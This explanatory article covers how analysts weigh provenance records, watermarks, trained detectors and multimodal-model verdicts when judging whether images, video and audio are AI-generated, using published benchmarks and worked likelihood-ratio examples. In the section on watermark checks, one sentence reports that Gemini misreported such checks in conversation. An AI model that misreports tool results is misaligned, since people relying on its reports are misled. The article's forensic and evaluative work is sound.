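Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard's success. Its own researchers nevertheless set a demanding test for relying on a record. Young and colleagues considered what an analyst could find when a company had applied three things to a file: a signed record, a watermark, and a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the picture's appearance and stored in a database. They listed 60 possible combinations of results, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 came down to two routes:

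- the file carries a signed record that passes every check, including the hash
- the file has lost its record, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of the record, and the hash in that copy matches the file

The second route relies on matching the file's hash, so it fails as soon as somebody edits the file. Fingerprints never give high confidence by themselves, because different pictures can produce the same code. They are useful to an investigator who can compare the candidate pictures by eye.

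High confidence here means that the file and the statements attached to it are unchanged since someone signed them. Whether the statements are accurate depends on where the signing took place. In a company's data centre, the company controls both the generator and the signing key. On a personal computer, the owner can alter any program, including the one that writes the record. Phones fall in between because they can isolate the signing software fairly well from the owner and other apps. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence results without secure hardware, and the Nikon case supports their conclusion.

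As a result, the best-protected records are on synthetic images that a large company generates in its own data centre, and these records only confirm that the images are synthetic. Newsrooms most need trustworthy records for photographs taken in a flood or a war without a network connection, but those photographs tend to have the least secure records.

Since version 2.3, certificates have included a security level that lets a validator distinguish well-protected signers from poorly protected ones. The level is worth checking, but it covers only some of the risks. According to the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab, C2PA listed the Pixel 10 at its maximum assurance level, yet the researchers could alter location data from that phone family.

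Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic material look synthetic. When an AI tool erases the smear from the town hall photograph, it accurately records an AI edit and may add a watermark. A service that checks only the watermark might then label the whole picture AI-generated, and anyone embarrassed by the flood could cite that label. A better service would show the full record, with a thumbnail of the original and an outline of the edited area, so the reader could see that only the smear had been removed. This attack requires no forgery, and an innocent editor can cause the same confusion by accident.

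Conversely, an attacker can put a camera's signature on a synthetic picture. The defence is an up-to-date trust list that excludes compromised keys, but this part of the system failed to block the revoked Nikon certificate.

### What a generator's watermark can show

SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, changes a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but a matching detector can recognise the changes. Because the signal is in the pixels and not in data attached to the file, it can survive a screenshot, which discards a signed record. The watermark carries much less information than a signed record does. A detector can indicate that a participating company's tools handled the picture, but not who asked for it or why.

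Google does not publish the full workings of SynthID, but a test of a similar system shows how such a detector works. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides 256 bits in each picture. The detector reads 256 bits from a picture and counts how many match the watermark. About half should match by chance in an unmarked picture, and the researchers counted anything above 75% as a detection. Their 500 unmarked pictures averaged 50.2%, and none crossed the threshold. The marked pictures averaged 99.9%. If the bits match as randomly as coin flips, an unmarked picture would cross the threshold less than once in a hundred trillion tries.

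Such accidental matches are therefore a minor worry, at least for a well-designed watermark. It matters more which generators add one. Google's Gemini models mark their images with SynthID and also attach a signed record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface would carry SynthID too. OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio in July. Meta has its own family of watermarks. Open-source generators that people run on their own computers don't have to add any. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which only 38% of the image generators surveyed had adequate watermarking.

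OpenAI also runs a public tool that looks for its own signed records and for SynthID marks from OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote on its help page that if the tool found either signal, OpenAI's tools had generated the image, and that errors were rare. It has since used more cautious wording. By August, the help page referred to content "generated by, or exported from" OpenAI's tools, and the verification page refers to files they have "processed". If somebody uploaded a genuine photograph to ChatGPT for a small repair, a positive result would mean the image was synthetic under the first wording, but might mean only that it had passed through the service under the later ones.

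A hit is still much stronger evidence than a miss. Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a picture of the flooded square shows an invented scene, and that 40% of invented pictures and 0.1% of genuine ones carry a detectable watermark when they arrive. A hit then has a likelihood ratio of 400, which raises the 20% to 99%. A miss has a ratio of about 0.6, which lowers it to 13%.

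Both results are weaker evidence in a dispute. If so many people retouch their photographs with AI that 5% of genuine pictures carry the mark, the ratio for a hit falls to 8 and belief reaches only 67%. A miss loses nearly all its value against a deliberate forger, who can choose a generator that adds no watermark. Determined people can also remove watermarks, and Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat even the best ones. OpenAI draws no conclusion when its tool finds nothing. Its help page lists innocent explanations, including heavy compression, an unsupported product and an audio clip that is too short.

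IPTC warns that all current watermarking methods produce some false positives, and recommends keeping a thumbnail of the original so that a person can confirm the match. The American fact-checking site Snopes includes SynthID results in nearly all its articles on fake images because the check is convenient, but advises against relying on it alone. An AI analyst should also get the result directly from the detector, because Gemini has misreported such checks in conversation.

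### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

In July 2026, a fake picture and a genuine one of Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, tested these rules within a week. McConnell had been largely out of sight since he went to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June. On 7 July, an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. Payne (2026) ran it through OpenAI's tool, which found a SynthID watermark, and reported the result in the Lead Stories article *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*.

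Snopes also found the watermark in a hospital picture of the senator, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). The watermark survived even though people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on Reddit and X, which would have removed a signed record. TNW called the case SynthID's first high-profile success.

A watermark hit alone would not have ruled out that somebody had retouched a real hospital photograph. Payne gave other reasons to discount the picture: tubes merged, the machines in the background were distorted, and no credible news outlet had reported that McConnell was on life support. The watermark made it highly probable that the picture was synthetic, but it provided no evidence about how ill he was.

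On 12 July, Mitch McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, holding a newspaper. Many people immediately called it AI-generated or said it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. McCullough (2026) investigated these claims for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*. The OpenAI and Google tools found no signals. A genuine photograph would give this result, but so would a fake from an open-source generator.

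Other evidence did more to support the photograph. Two forensic teams examined it using methods that need no watermark and found no sign that it had been generated. The newspaper was consistent with the Washington Post's sports page for 12 July. A photograph from 2023 or a fake prepared in advance could not easily have matched that page. A secure camera record might have settled the argument sooner. Young and colleagues go further, saying that a digital signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake.

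During the dispute, some people also shared a supposed enlargement of the newspaper, full of garbled lettering, as proof that the whole photograph was synthetic. Thompson (2026) found in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear In Mitch McConnell's Proof Of Life Photo* that AI had invented the lettering, and that enlarging the real photograph only made the blurry text bigger. Detecting a watermark in the close-up would have shown that AI was used to make the close-up, but not whether the photograph was synthetic. An analyst therefore has to run the check on the earliest available copy of the disputed file, not on a crop or enhancement of it.

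### When the record and the watermark disagree

A file can have a watermark from an AI generator and also a valid signed record that doesn't mention AI. Nemecek and colleagues set out to show that this can happen and that a checker could catch it. They generated 500 images and applied seven treatments to each, which produced 3,500 test images. Some had neither a watermark nor a signed record, some had only a watermark, and some had both. Among those with both, one set had a record that disclosed the AI origin, and the others had a record that mentioned only an edit in a photo program.

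The researchers then loaded one of the images into Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The site displayed the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest record and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. It didn't look for the watermark in either case. The researchers proposed checking both signals and sorting each file by the combination. The table gives their names for the combinations, with a suggested reading of each.

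| Signed record | Watermark | Name in the study | Images tested | How an analyst might read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Silent Zone | 500 | Almost no evidence about origin |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Fragile Provenance | 500 | An AI tool made or processed the file; look for an original |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated Content | 0 | Depends on the signer and on what the record contains |
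| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Verified Synthetic | 500 | Strong evidence of AI use; check whether it covers the whole picture |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | Authenticated Fake | 2,000 | The record is incomplete or misleading; find out what it left out |

The method sorted every image correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot before signing. But the researchers had added the signals themselves, so the test mainly showed that one robust watermark survives three mild kinds of damage. They used no photographs from a camera, so the test can't show how often the method would wrongly flag a genuine one.

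Two of the names are also misleading, including "Authenticated Content", which covers any file with a valid record and no detected watermark. The study never tested this combination. An OpenAI image from 2025 could have a valid record disclosing that it was made with AI but no SynthID watermark, because OpenAI had not yet adopted SynthID. The method would still label it "Authenticated Content". An analyst should therefore read the record before looking up the combination. If the record discloses AI generation and its signature is valid, a missing watermark hardly matters.

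"Authenticated Fake" is too harsh a label for some of the files it would cover. If the picture editor used a watermarking AI tool on the lens smear, lost the record of that step, and then exported the photograph from an ordinary editing program, the file would get that label even though the scene was real. The contradiction proves that the file's recorded history is incomplete, so the analyst has to find out whether AI made the whole picture or a small part of it. The quickest way is usually to ask the publisher for the unedited original.

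The experiment is also limited because the researchers issued the certificate themselves, so the public validator showed a warning that it did not recognise the issuer. They argue that a certificate from a trusted issuer would remove the warning but not the contradiction. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The misleading record described the image as edited instead of created. It also left out the field for the type of source, which Nemecek and colleagues say the standard allows. An analyst can look for records that begin with an edit and have no information about where the picture came from. Such a record is weak evidence that the picture came from a camera, even if the signature is valid.

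When they wrote their paper, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no service that compared the two signals. OpenAI's tool now looks for both, but only those from OpenAI. A newsroom can compare the signals itself by running a validator and the main companies' watermark detectors on the same file. Keeping each result separate lets the decision-maker see any conflict.

### Marking law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated, as far as is technically feasible. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that this requirement would take effect in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to IPTC, the code of practice that accompanies the Act recommends using watermarks and signed records together. On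 5 October, OpenAI said it was extending its origin signals to text in the EU to comply.

Synthetic files may lack a mark even after the start date. Synthetic pictures from before August 2026 are still in circulation, and any transition period for generators already on the market would give those generators longer to produce unmarked files. An analyst who wants to treat a missing mark as evidence should check which deadline applied to the generator under the version of the Act in force at the time.

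California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues summarised it in January, requires large platforms from January 2027 to detect standard origin data in the files they distribute, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders must offer an option to add such data. If platforms comply, fewer records will disappear on upload, and a missing record will gradually become more informative. Young and colleagues also see a risk that platforms will display ordinary, unsigned metadata alongside signed records, which would make easily edited dates and places look official.

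Wider watermarking would help most with casual fakes, which people make with whatever generator is at hand. If the law raised the share of synthetic pictures with a detectable watermark from 40% to 70%, finding no watermark on a picture from a casual user would lower an analyst's suspicion that it is synthetic from 20% to about 7%, instead of to 13%. Someone who set out to deceive could still pick an open-source model with no watermark, so the analyst's suspicion of a picture from that person should stay close to 20%.

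## Detectors trained to recognise synthetic media

When a forger picks a generator that doesn't watermark its output, the analyst gets a file with no signed record either. The analyst can still run a detector on the file. A detector is a classifier that responds to traces the generator left by accident, so it doesn't need cooperation from the generator's maker.

### What a detector learns

Training starts with two collections of files, one captured by cameras or microphones and one synthetic. The detector, usually a neural network, takes in a file and outputs a number, often between 0 and 1. A training program compares that number with the correct label, adjusts the detector to reduce the error, and repeats this for many thousands of files. The developers then choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the tool reports "AI-generated".

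The network learns whatever separates the real examples from the synthetic ones, so nobody has to specify the traces. Many image generators work on a small internal grid and enlarge it, which can leave regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. The detector NPR uses these relationships. Another, F3Net, analyses the picture's frequencies, where repeated fine patterns stand out. Video detectors also use changes between frames, such as unnaturally smooth or uneven motion. Speech detectors work on the raw sound wave, its frequencies, or features from a larger model already trained on a lot of speech.

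A detector can also learn accidental patterns in how its training data was assembled. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Skyra, a multimodal model fine-tuned (trained further) to detect AI video. Skyra receives 16 frames, each labelled with its time in the clip. One version flagged 34% of clips from a generator called Wan2.2 when their lengths varied, and 96% when every clip lasted about five seconds. Clips from other generators were also flagged more often if they ended at exactly five seconds, but this difference almost vanished when the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers without changing the pictures. In Skyra's training data, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with the label. Skyra had partly learned to recognise a clip length, so a forger might escape detection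 by trimming the clip.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A detector's scores depend on what share of its training data was synthetic, even if it is perfectly calibrated on that data, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the item is synthetic. If half the training files were synthetic, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If nine in ten were synthetic, the same score corresponds to a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

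The remedy is to run the detector on labelled items like the one in question and count how often each range of scores occurs. Suppose a newsroom does this with 1,000 genuine flood pictures and 1,000 synthetic ones. The counts here are invented:

| Score | Genuine | Synthetic | Likelihood ratio for "synthetic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 200 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
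| Above 0.95 | 10 | 300 | 30 |

Each ratio is the synthetic share in that row divided by the genuine share. If the analyst starts out thinking an item is 20% likely to be synthetic, a score of 0.97 raises that to 88%, and a score of 0.85 raises it to 50%. A tool that reports only "AI-generated" for anything above 0.8 merges the last two rows. Its hit rate (the share of synthetic items it flags) is 50%, and its false-alarm rate (the share of genuine items it flags) is 6%. A flag therefore has a ratio of about 8, which is too high for a score of 0.85 and too low for 0.97.

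These ratios hold only while new items resemble the labelled ones. When they don't, a detector can fail in two ways, and a speech detector tested by Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) in *ML-ITW* showed both. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, which would be 50% for guessing. On an older collection of English clips from YouTube, the detector's AUC was 97%, but only 56% of its verdicts were right because its scores had shifted relative to its threshold. Recounting the scores on a labelled sample would have fixed most of that. On newer clips in 14 languages, its AUC was 51%, so its scores barely separated synthetic clips from genuine ones, and no choice of threshold could have fixed that.

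### New generators and new subjects

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, documented this problem for an earlier generation of fakes. They collected images, audio and video that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-manipulated. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on this collection than on earlier test sets. For the speech detector AASIST, it fell from nearly perfect to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. After further training on part of the new collection, AASIST reached 0.91 on the rest, so the problem had been its training data rather than its design.

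Many video detectors were trained on faces, and their accuracy was 17% lower on videos where the forger had altered something else, such as an object or a location. Background music, which anyone can add to a fake, raised the miss rate of the retrained speech detectors by 26%.

*FVBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test for video, with over 120,000 real, AI-edited and fully generated videos, the synthetic ones from 42 models. According to a third-party summary on the website Papernotes, detectors scored nearly 100% on videos from generators they had trained on and much lower on videos from others. One specialised detector, DeMamba, recognised 97% of real videos but flagged only 3.3% of generated ones. Since it also wrongly flagged about 3% of real videos, a flag was almost no evidence that a video was generated.

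### Crisis footage in RA-Bench

RA-Bench, a test set that Liang and colleagues released in August 2026, most closely resembles the case of the flooded town. It contains 1,830 clips of real disasters, wars, accidents and other public events. The researchers gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a written description, as a forger might do with a photograph from the scene. Some companies' safety filters blocked requests, which left 16,056 generated clips. All the clips were silent and in the same video format, so neither sound nor format could reveal which ones were generated.

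None of the 19 detectors tested on RA-Bench was reliable. They included seven conventional classifiers, two fine-tuned multimodal models, and ten general-purpose models without special training. The conventional classifiers had AUCs between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests, but on RA-Bench their average AUC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. With thresholds set so that they flagged 5% of real clips, they caught on average 6.7% of the clips from open-source generators and 4.4% of those from commercial ones. Catching 95% of the generated clips would have meant flagging more than 80% of the real ones.

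The researchers then imitated what happens to a video on social media, using 150 of the real clips and their generated counterparts. They recompressed every clip, halved its width and height, cut it to eight frames a second and added a made-up news badge. The table gives average results. For the fine-tuned models, which were run in five configurations, the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and hit rates.

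| Detectors | Condition | Hits | False alarms | Ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven conventional | Original | 5.7% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Seven conventional | All four changes | 2.8% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned models | Original | 46.0% | 27.0% | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned models | Recompressed only | 29.9% | 20.9% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned models | All four changes | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

It is safest to conclude that neither a flag nor a pass from these models means much once a clip has been through this kind of processing. Taken literally, the last row means that a flag on a processed clip is evidence that the clip is real, but it would be unwise to rely on that because the pattern could reverse with another generator. The news badge is particularly worrying because adding it to recompressed clips cut the hit rate from 30% to 14%, although the scene was the same.

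RA-Bench is a hard test because every fake starts from a real frame. When Wan2.2 generated clips from text alone, the fine-tuned models flagged 71% of them. They flagged 43% when the generator also had the real first frame, and 28% when it had the real last frame as well. A forger who has genuine photographs of the scene is therefore harder to catch. The conventional classifiers did worst on the text-only clips, with an average AUC of 33%, meaning that they usually rated the real clip as more likely to be fake. Reversing their scores would have helped on those clips, but an analyst would have to know in advance how the clip was made. The test did not include commercial detection services.

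### Commercial tools on political fakes

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors, including commercial services, on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of mostly American political media that had circulated on social platforms. The best academic detectors had AUCs of about 75% on images and 74% on videos, while several commercial tools had AUCs of around 95% on images. Three detectors from a concluded US government programme each missed more than 80% of the fake images.

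Accuracy is a poor guide in this test because most of the items were fake. A tool that always answered "fake" would have been right about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos, and no commercial tool beat it on videos. Those two figures imply that there were only 32 real images and 32 real videos, which makes it possible to work out how often each tool flagged something real:

| Tool | Media | Accuracy | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Ratio for a flag |
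|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | Images | 89% | 176 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 28 |
| Reality Defender | Images | 94% | 188 of 199 | 4 of 32 | 7.6 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 75% | 117 of 141 | 19 of 32 | 1.4 |
| Hive Moderation | Videos | 45% | 48 of 141 | 3 of 32 | 3.6 |

In both pairs, a flag from the less accurate tool is more informative. Hive missed most of the fakes and flagged only three real videos, so it tends to call fake videos real, although Lin and colleagues describe it as strongly inclined to call real videos fake. AI or Not's results also show why a ratio measured on images can't be applied to video.

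The test counts memes and ordinary photo editing as "fake", so a tool could correctly find no AI in a picture and still be marked wrong. Some of the real items were included because people had accused them of being fake, and these may be harder to judge than ordinary photographs. The tools have also had more than a year of updates since September 2025.

Extra blurring and compression made little difference to most of the academic detectors in this study. This seems to contradict RA-Bench, probably because this study's items had already been through social media, while the RA-Bench clips started out clean. Real pictures in the political collection also had different frequency patterns from those in laboratory datasets, partly because platforms had compressed and shrunk them. A false-alarm rate measured on clean photographs may therefore be wrong for photographs from a social media feed, even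 if no new generator has appeared.

### Cloned speech

Audio deserves separate treatment because a voice message has no scenery for the analyst to check. In March 2026, Li and colleagues published ML-ITW, a dataset of 28 hours of genuine and synthetic speech by 180 public figures, collected from seven platforms. They tested 11 detectors on it and reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

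Seven of the 11 detectors had equal error rates below 2% on a standard laboratory test, but all 11 had rates between 40% and 50% on ML-ITW. At 40%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Training data again made a large difference. One design had an error rate of 49% after training on the laboratory set and 28% after training on SpoofCeleb, a more varied collection. At 28%, a flag still has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6.

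Error rates varied widely by language. AASIST's was 5% in Hungarian and 54% in Ukrainian, and another detector's was 1% in Hebrew and 80% in French. Some of these samples are small, but the spread suggests that an English error rate is unreliable for a recording in another language. The clips were short, about four seconds on average. A longer recording gives a detector more data, although all of it has been through the same compression.

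Newer speech generators also make detection harder. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the established audio benchmarks contain no speech from recent systems such as Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS.

Current commercial detectors may be much better than the published models in ML-ITW. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper that promotes one company's product, cites an October leaderboard on which 13 systems scored above 95%. If such a system were right about 95% of both genuine and synthetic recordings, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 19. That would be useful evidence, but a buyer should confirm the figure on recordings like their own, in the same languages and with the same compression.

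### What a flag means when 2% of items are synthetic

Suppose a news agency receives 10,000 crisis clips, of which 200 (2%) are synthetic and 9,800 are real. The agency screens them with ForgeLens, which had the highest average AUC of the conventional classifiers in RA-Bench. In that benchmark, at a threshold that flags 5% of real clips, it caught 18.3% of the clips from open-source generators.

- It flags about 37 of the 200 synthetic clips.
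- It also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine clips.
- Of the 527 flagged clips, 37 are synthetic, or about 7%.

The odds formula gives the same answer, with a likelihood ratio of 18.3 divided by 5, or about 3.7. An editor who rejected every flagged clip would throw out 13 genuine clips for each fake. The 9,473 clips that passed would still include 163 fakes, so a pass lowers the chance that a clip is synthetic from 2% to only 1.7%. ForgeLens caught 9.7% of clips from commercial generators, and at that rate a flagged clip would have a 4% chance of being synthetic.

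A better detector helps, but perhaps less than its accuracy suggests. At the same base rate, AI or Not's results on political images imply that a flagged picture has a 37% chance of being synthetic. This figure depends heavily on one false alarm among only 32 real images. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 16%, so the chance that a flagged picture is synthetic could be anywhere from about 10% to 96%.

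For a flagged item to have a 90% chance of being fake at this base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 440. A detector that catches 88% of fakes would need a false-alarm rate of 0.2% to reach that ratio. To show that rate with reasonable confidence, somebody would have to run the detector on about 1,500 genuine items, similar to the ones it will screen, and get no false alarms.

### Several detectors are not independent votes

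Running two more detectors after a weak result from the first adds nothing if all three always flag the same clips. Suppose an analyst has a 2% suspicion that a clip is synthetic, and three such detectors flag it, each with ForgeLens's ratio of 3.7. The chance that the clip is synthetic rises to 7% with the first detector and stays there. Multiplying the three ratios would give about 49 and wrongly raise the chance to 50%.

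Multiplying detectors' ratios requires the detectors to be independent both among genuine items and among synthetic ones, and detectors trained on similar data are unlikely to be. A dark, heavily compressed phone video may be unusual for all of them because none of their training sets had many such videos, and they may all miss a new generator's output for the same reason. Many also share components; several speech detectors, for example, start from the same pretrained model. In ML-ITW all 11 detectors failed together, and in RA-Bench every configuration of the fine-tuned models caught almost nothing after the full social-media processing. A unanimous "real" from such a group is hardly stronger evidence than the same result from one detector.

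Combining detectors can still help if their errors differ. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an ensemble for a competition in which teams had to detect speech from rivals' generators without knowing which ones they would face. In RA-Bench, ForgeLens and another classifier, DeCoF, each came first on four of the nine generators, so one might catch clips that the other misses.

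Analysts can measure how much evidence agreement between detectors provides by treating the group as a single detector and counting its joint results on labelled items. Suppose all three detectors flag 120 of 1,000 synthetic clips and 30 of 1,000 genuine ones. A unanimous flag is then 4 times as likely for a synthetic clip as for a genuine one, barely more than the ratio for one detector alone. If each detector falsely flagged 5% of genuine clips independently of the others, all three would flag the same genuine clip about once in 8,000 clips instead of 30 times in 1,000.

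## Suspicion, confidence and explanations in multimodal models

Most people who doubt a picture upload it to a chatbot and ask whether it is AI-generated, rather than running a forensic detector on it. The multimodal model behind the chatbot gives a verdict, usually with reasons and sometimes with a percentage. An analyst can treat that verdict like a detector's flag. The verdict's value depends on how often the model answers "AI" for synthetic pictures and how often it does so for real ones.

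### Sensitivity and response bias

Two models can be equally good at telling real pictures from synthetic ones, yet an "AI" verdict from one can be much stronger evidence because the other gives that verdict more readily. Signal detection theory measures this readiness separately from the ability to tell the pictures apart. It assumes that each picture produces some level of suspicion in the model, which answers "AI" when that level passes a threshold. It also assumes that the levels for real pictures form a bell curve, and that those for synthetic pictures form another of the same width but with a higher average.

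Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, measures response bias. It is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. Both come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, with an "AI" answer counting as a flag:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A negative c means that the judge leans towards "AI", and a positive c means that it leans towards "real". Here are three invented judges with the same sensitivity:

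| Judge | Synthetic called "AI" | Real called "AI" | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio for "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Even-handed | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Trusting | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | +1 | 22 |

The trusting judge misses half the synthetic pictures, but its "AI" verdict is eleven times as strong as evidence as the suspicious judge's. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the same formulas to test whether models can recognise individual animals. As a rough guide, it equates a d′ of 1 with about 69% accuracy on balanced questions, 2 with 84% and 3 with 93%.

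The distinction also matters for training people. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a session on the typical flaws of AI images raised analysts' d′ by 0.36, while c fell by only 0.12, a change that could easily be chance. Most of the examples in the session were synthetic, so it could have just made the analysts more suspicious, but that would have lowered c and left d′ unchanged.

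### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults

In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 multimodal models portraits from the same pool that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier study. The models judged 66 real photographs from the public Flickr-Faces-HQ collection and 132 synthetic counterparts. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each described every photograph and generated a new portrait from the description.

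Each adult practised on four portraits with feedback and then judged 20, half of them real. The models received four labelled examples and judged the 198 portraits one at a time, giving a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Kim and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on real portraits and accuracy on synthetic ones. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

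The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026. The best two, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 and Alibaba's qwen3-vl-235b, scored 87.1%, about level with adults in their twenties (88.5%) and thirties (87.7%). Accuracy among the adults fell with age, to 65.9% for people in their sixties. About four weeks later they tested five new releases. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, clearly above the youngest adults. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified every synthetic portrait but scored only 88.6%, because it misclassified 15 of the 66 real ones as synthetic.

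The table shows the two July leaders, the two models with the most extreme biases, and the adults. The ratios, and the d′ values for claude-opus-4.8 and llama-4-maverick, were calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Judge | Synthetic called "AI" | Real called "AI" | d′ | c | Ratio for "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 115 of 132 | 1 of 66 | 3.13 | +0.44 | 57 |
| claude-fable-5 | 132 of 132 | 15 of 66 | 3.41 | −0.97 | 4.4 |
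| claude-opus-4.8 | 127 of 132 | 45 of 66 | 1.27 | −1.10 | 1.4 |
| llama-4-maverick | 24 of 132 | 1 of 66 | 1.11 | +1.45 | 12 |
| Adults, all ages | 84.7% | 14.3% | 0.87 to 2.33 by age group | near 0 | 5.9 |

A perfect hit rate would make d′ infinite, so the researchers added half a case to each count before applying the formulas.

The sensitivities of claude-opus-4.8 and llama-4-maverick are close, but claude-opus-4.8 called 87% of all the portraits AI, while llama-4-maverick accepted nearly all of them as real. A user who asked both about the same photograph would often get contradictory answers, mostly because the models' thresholds for calling an image AI differ. A higher price also didn't guarantee a higher score, as claude-opus-4.8 scored 22.7 points below claude-sonnet-4.6, a cheaper model from the same company.

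Kim and colleagues call the models' biases non-human because the adults' average c was near zero at every age. But they compare single models with averages over age groups. A mix of very suspicious and very trusting people would also average near zero, so the result doesn't show that an individual fact-checker is unbiased.

### What a verdict of "AI" or "real" is worth

Suppose that 5% of the portraits an analyst receives are synthetic. An "AI" verdict from gpt-5.6-sol, which has a likelihood ratio of 57, raises the chance that a portrait is synthetic from 5% to about 75%. The same verdict from claude-fable-5, with a ratio of 4.4, raises it to only about 19%, so about four in five of the portraits it flagged would be real. claude-fable-5 had the higher measured sensitivity, but its threshold for calling a portrait synthetic is so low that its "AI" verdicts are weak evidence. An "AI" verdict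 from llama-4-maverick was stronger evidence, even though that model missed 82% of the synthetic portraits.

The ratio of 57 is based on a single false alarm, and one more would have halved it. For one error in 66, the Wilson score interval, which Kim and colleagues use for such rates, gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 8.1%. With the hit rate held fixed, the ratio could then be anywhere from about 11 to 325, and the 75% anywhere from 36% to 94%. The 19% for claude-fable-5 is firmer because it is based on 15 errors, and its range is 13% to 27%. The two models' percentage ranges don't overlap, so on portraits like these an "AI" verdict from gpt-5.6-sol is very probably stronger evidence than one from claude-fable-5, though how much stronger is uncertain.

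The researchers also reran gpt-5.6-sol at its maximum reasoning effort, and it misjudged no real portraits. Its verdicts could still be wrong, since zero errors in 66 real portraits is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.5%. The extra effort led it to judge only one more portrait correctly in each of the three groups (real, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3).

The order reverses for "real" verdicts. gpt-5.6-sol called 17 of the 132 synthetic portraits real, along with 65 of the 66 real ones. Its "real" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.13 for "synthetic", which lowers a 50% suspicion to about 12%. ChatGPT-4o had made 13 of those 17 portraits, so the verdict is less reassuring when a forger may have used that generator. claude-fable-5 called none of the synthetic portraits real. Even with a miss rate of 2.8%, the top of the Wilson interval, its "real" verdict would lower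 a 50% suspicion to 3.5%.

An analyst with access to both models might therefore give most weight to an "AI" verdict from gpt-5.6-sol and a "real" verdict from claude-fable-5. If the same portrait got both verdicts, the analyst couldn't simply multiply the two ratios, because the models' errors may be related. Kim and colleagues have published each model's answer for every portrait, so the analyst should be able to count how often that combination occurred for real and for synthetic portraits.

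### Newer generators and different examples

These ratios come from tests on clean, square portraits from two generators as they were in July 2025. They are not direct evidence of how models would judge an image of a flooded town square, a video or a picture that has been through several messaging apps. RA-Bench, the test of crisis footage, included ten general-purpose models among its 19 detectors, and none was reliable. The photographs in the portrait test were also public, and the synthetic versions had been online since August 2025, so some models may have trained on them, which would inflate the results.

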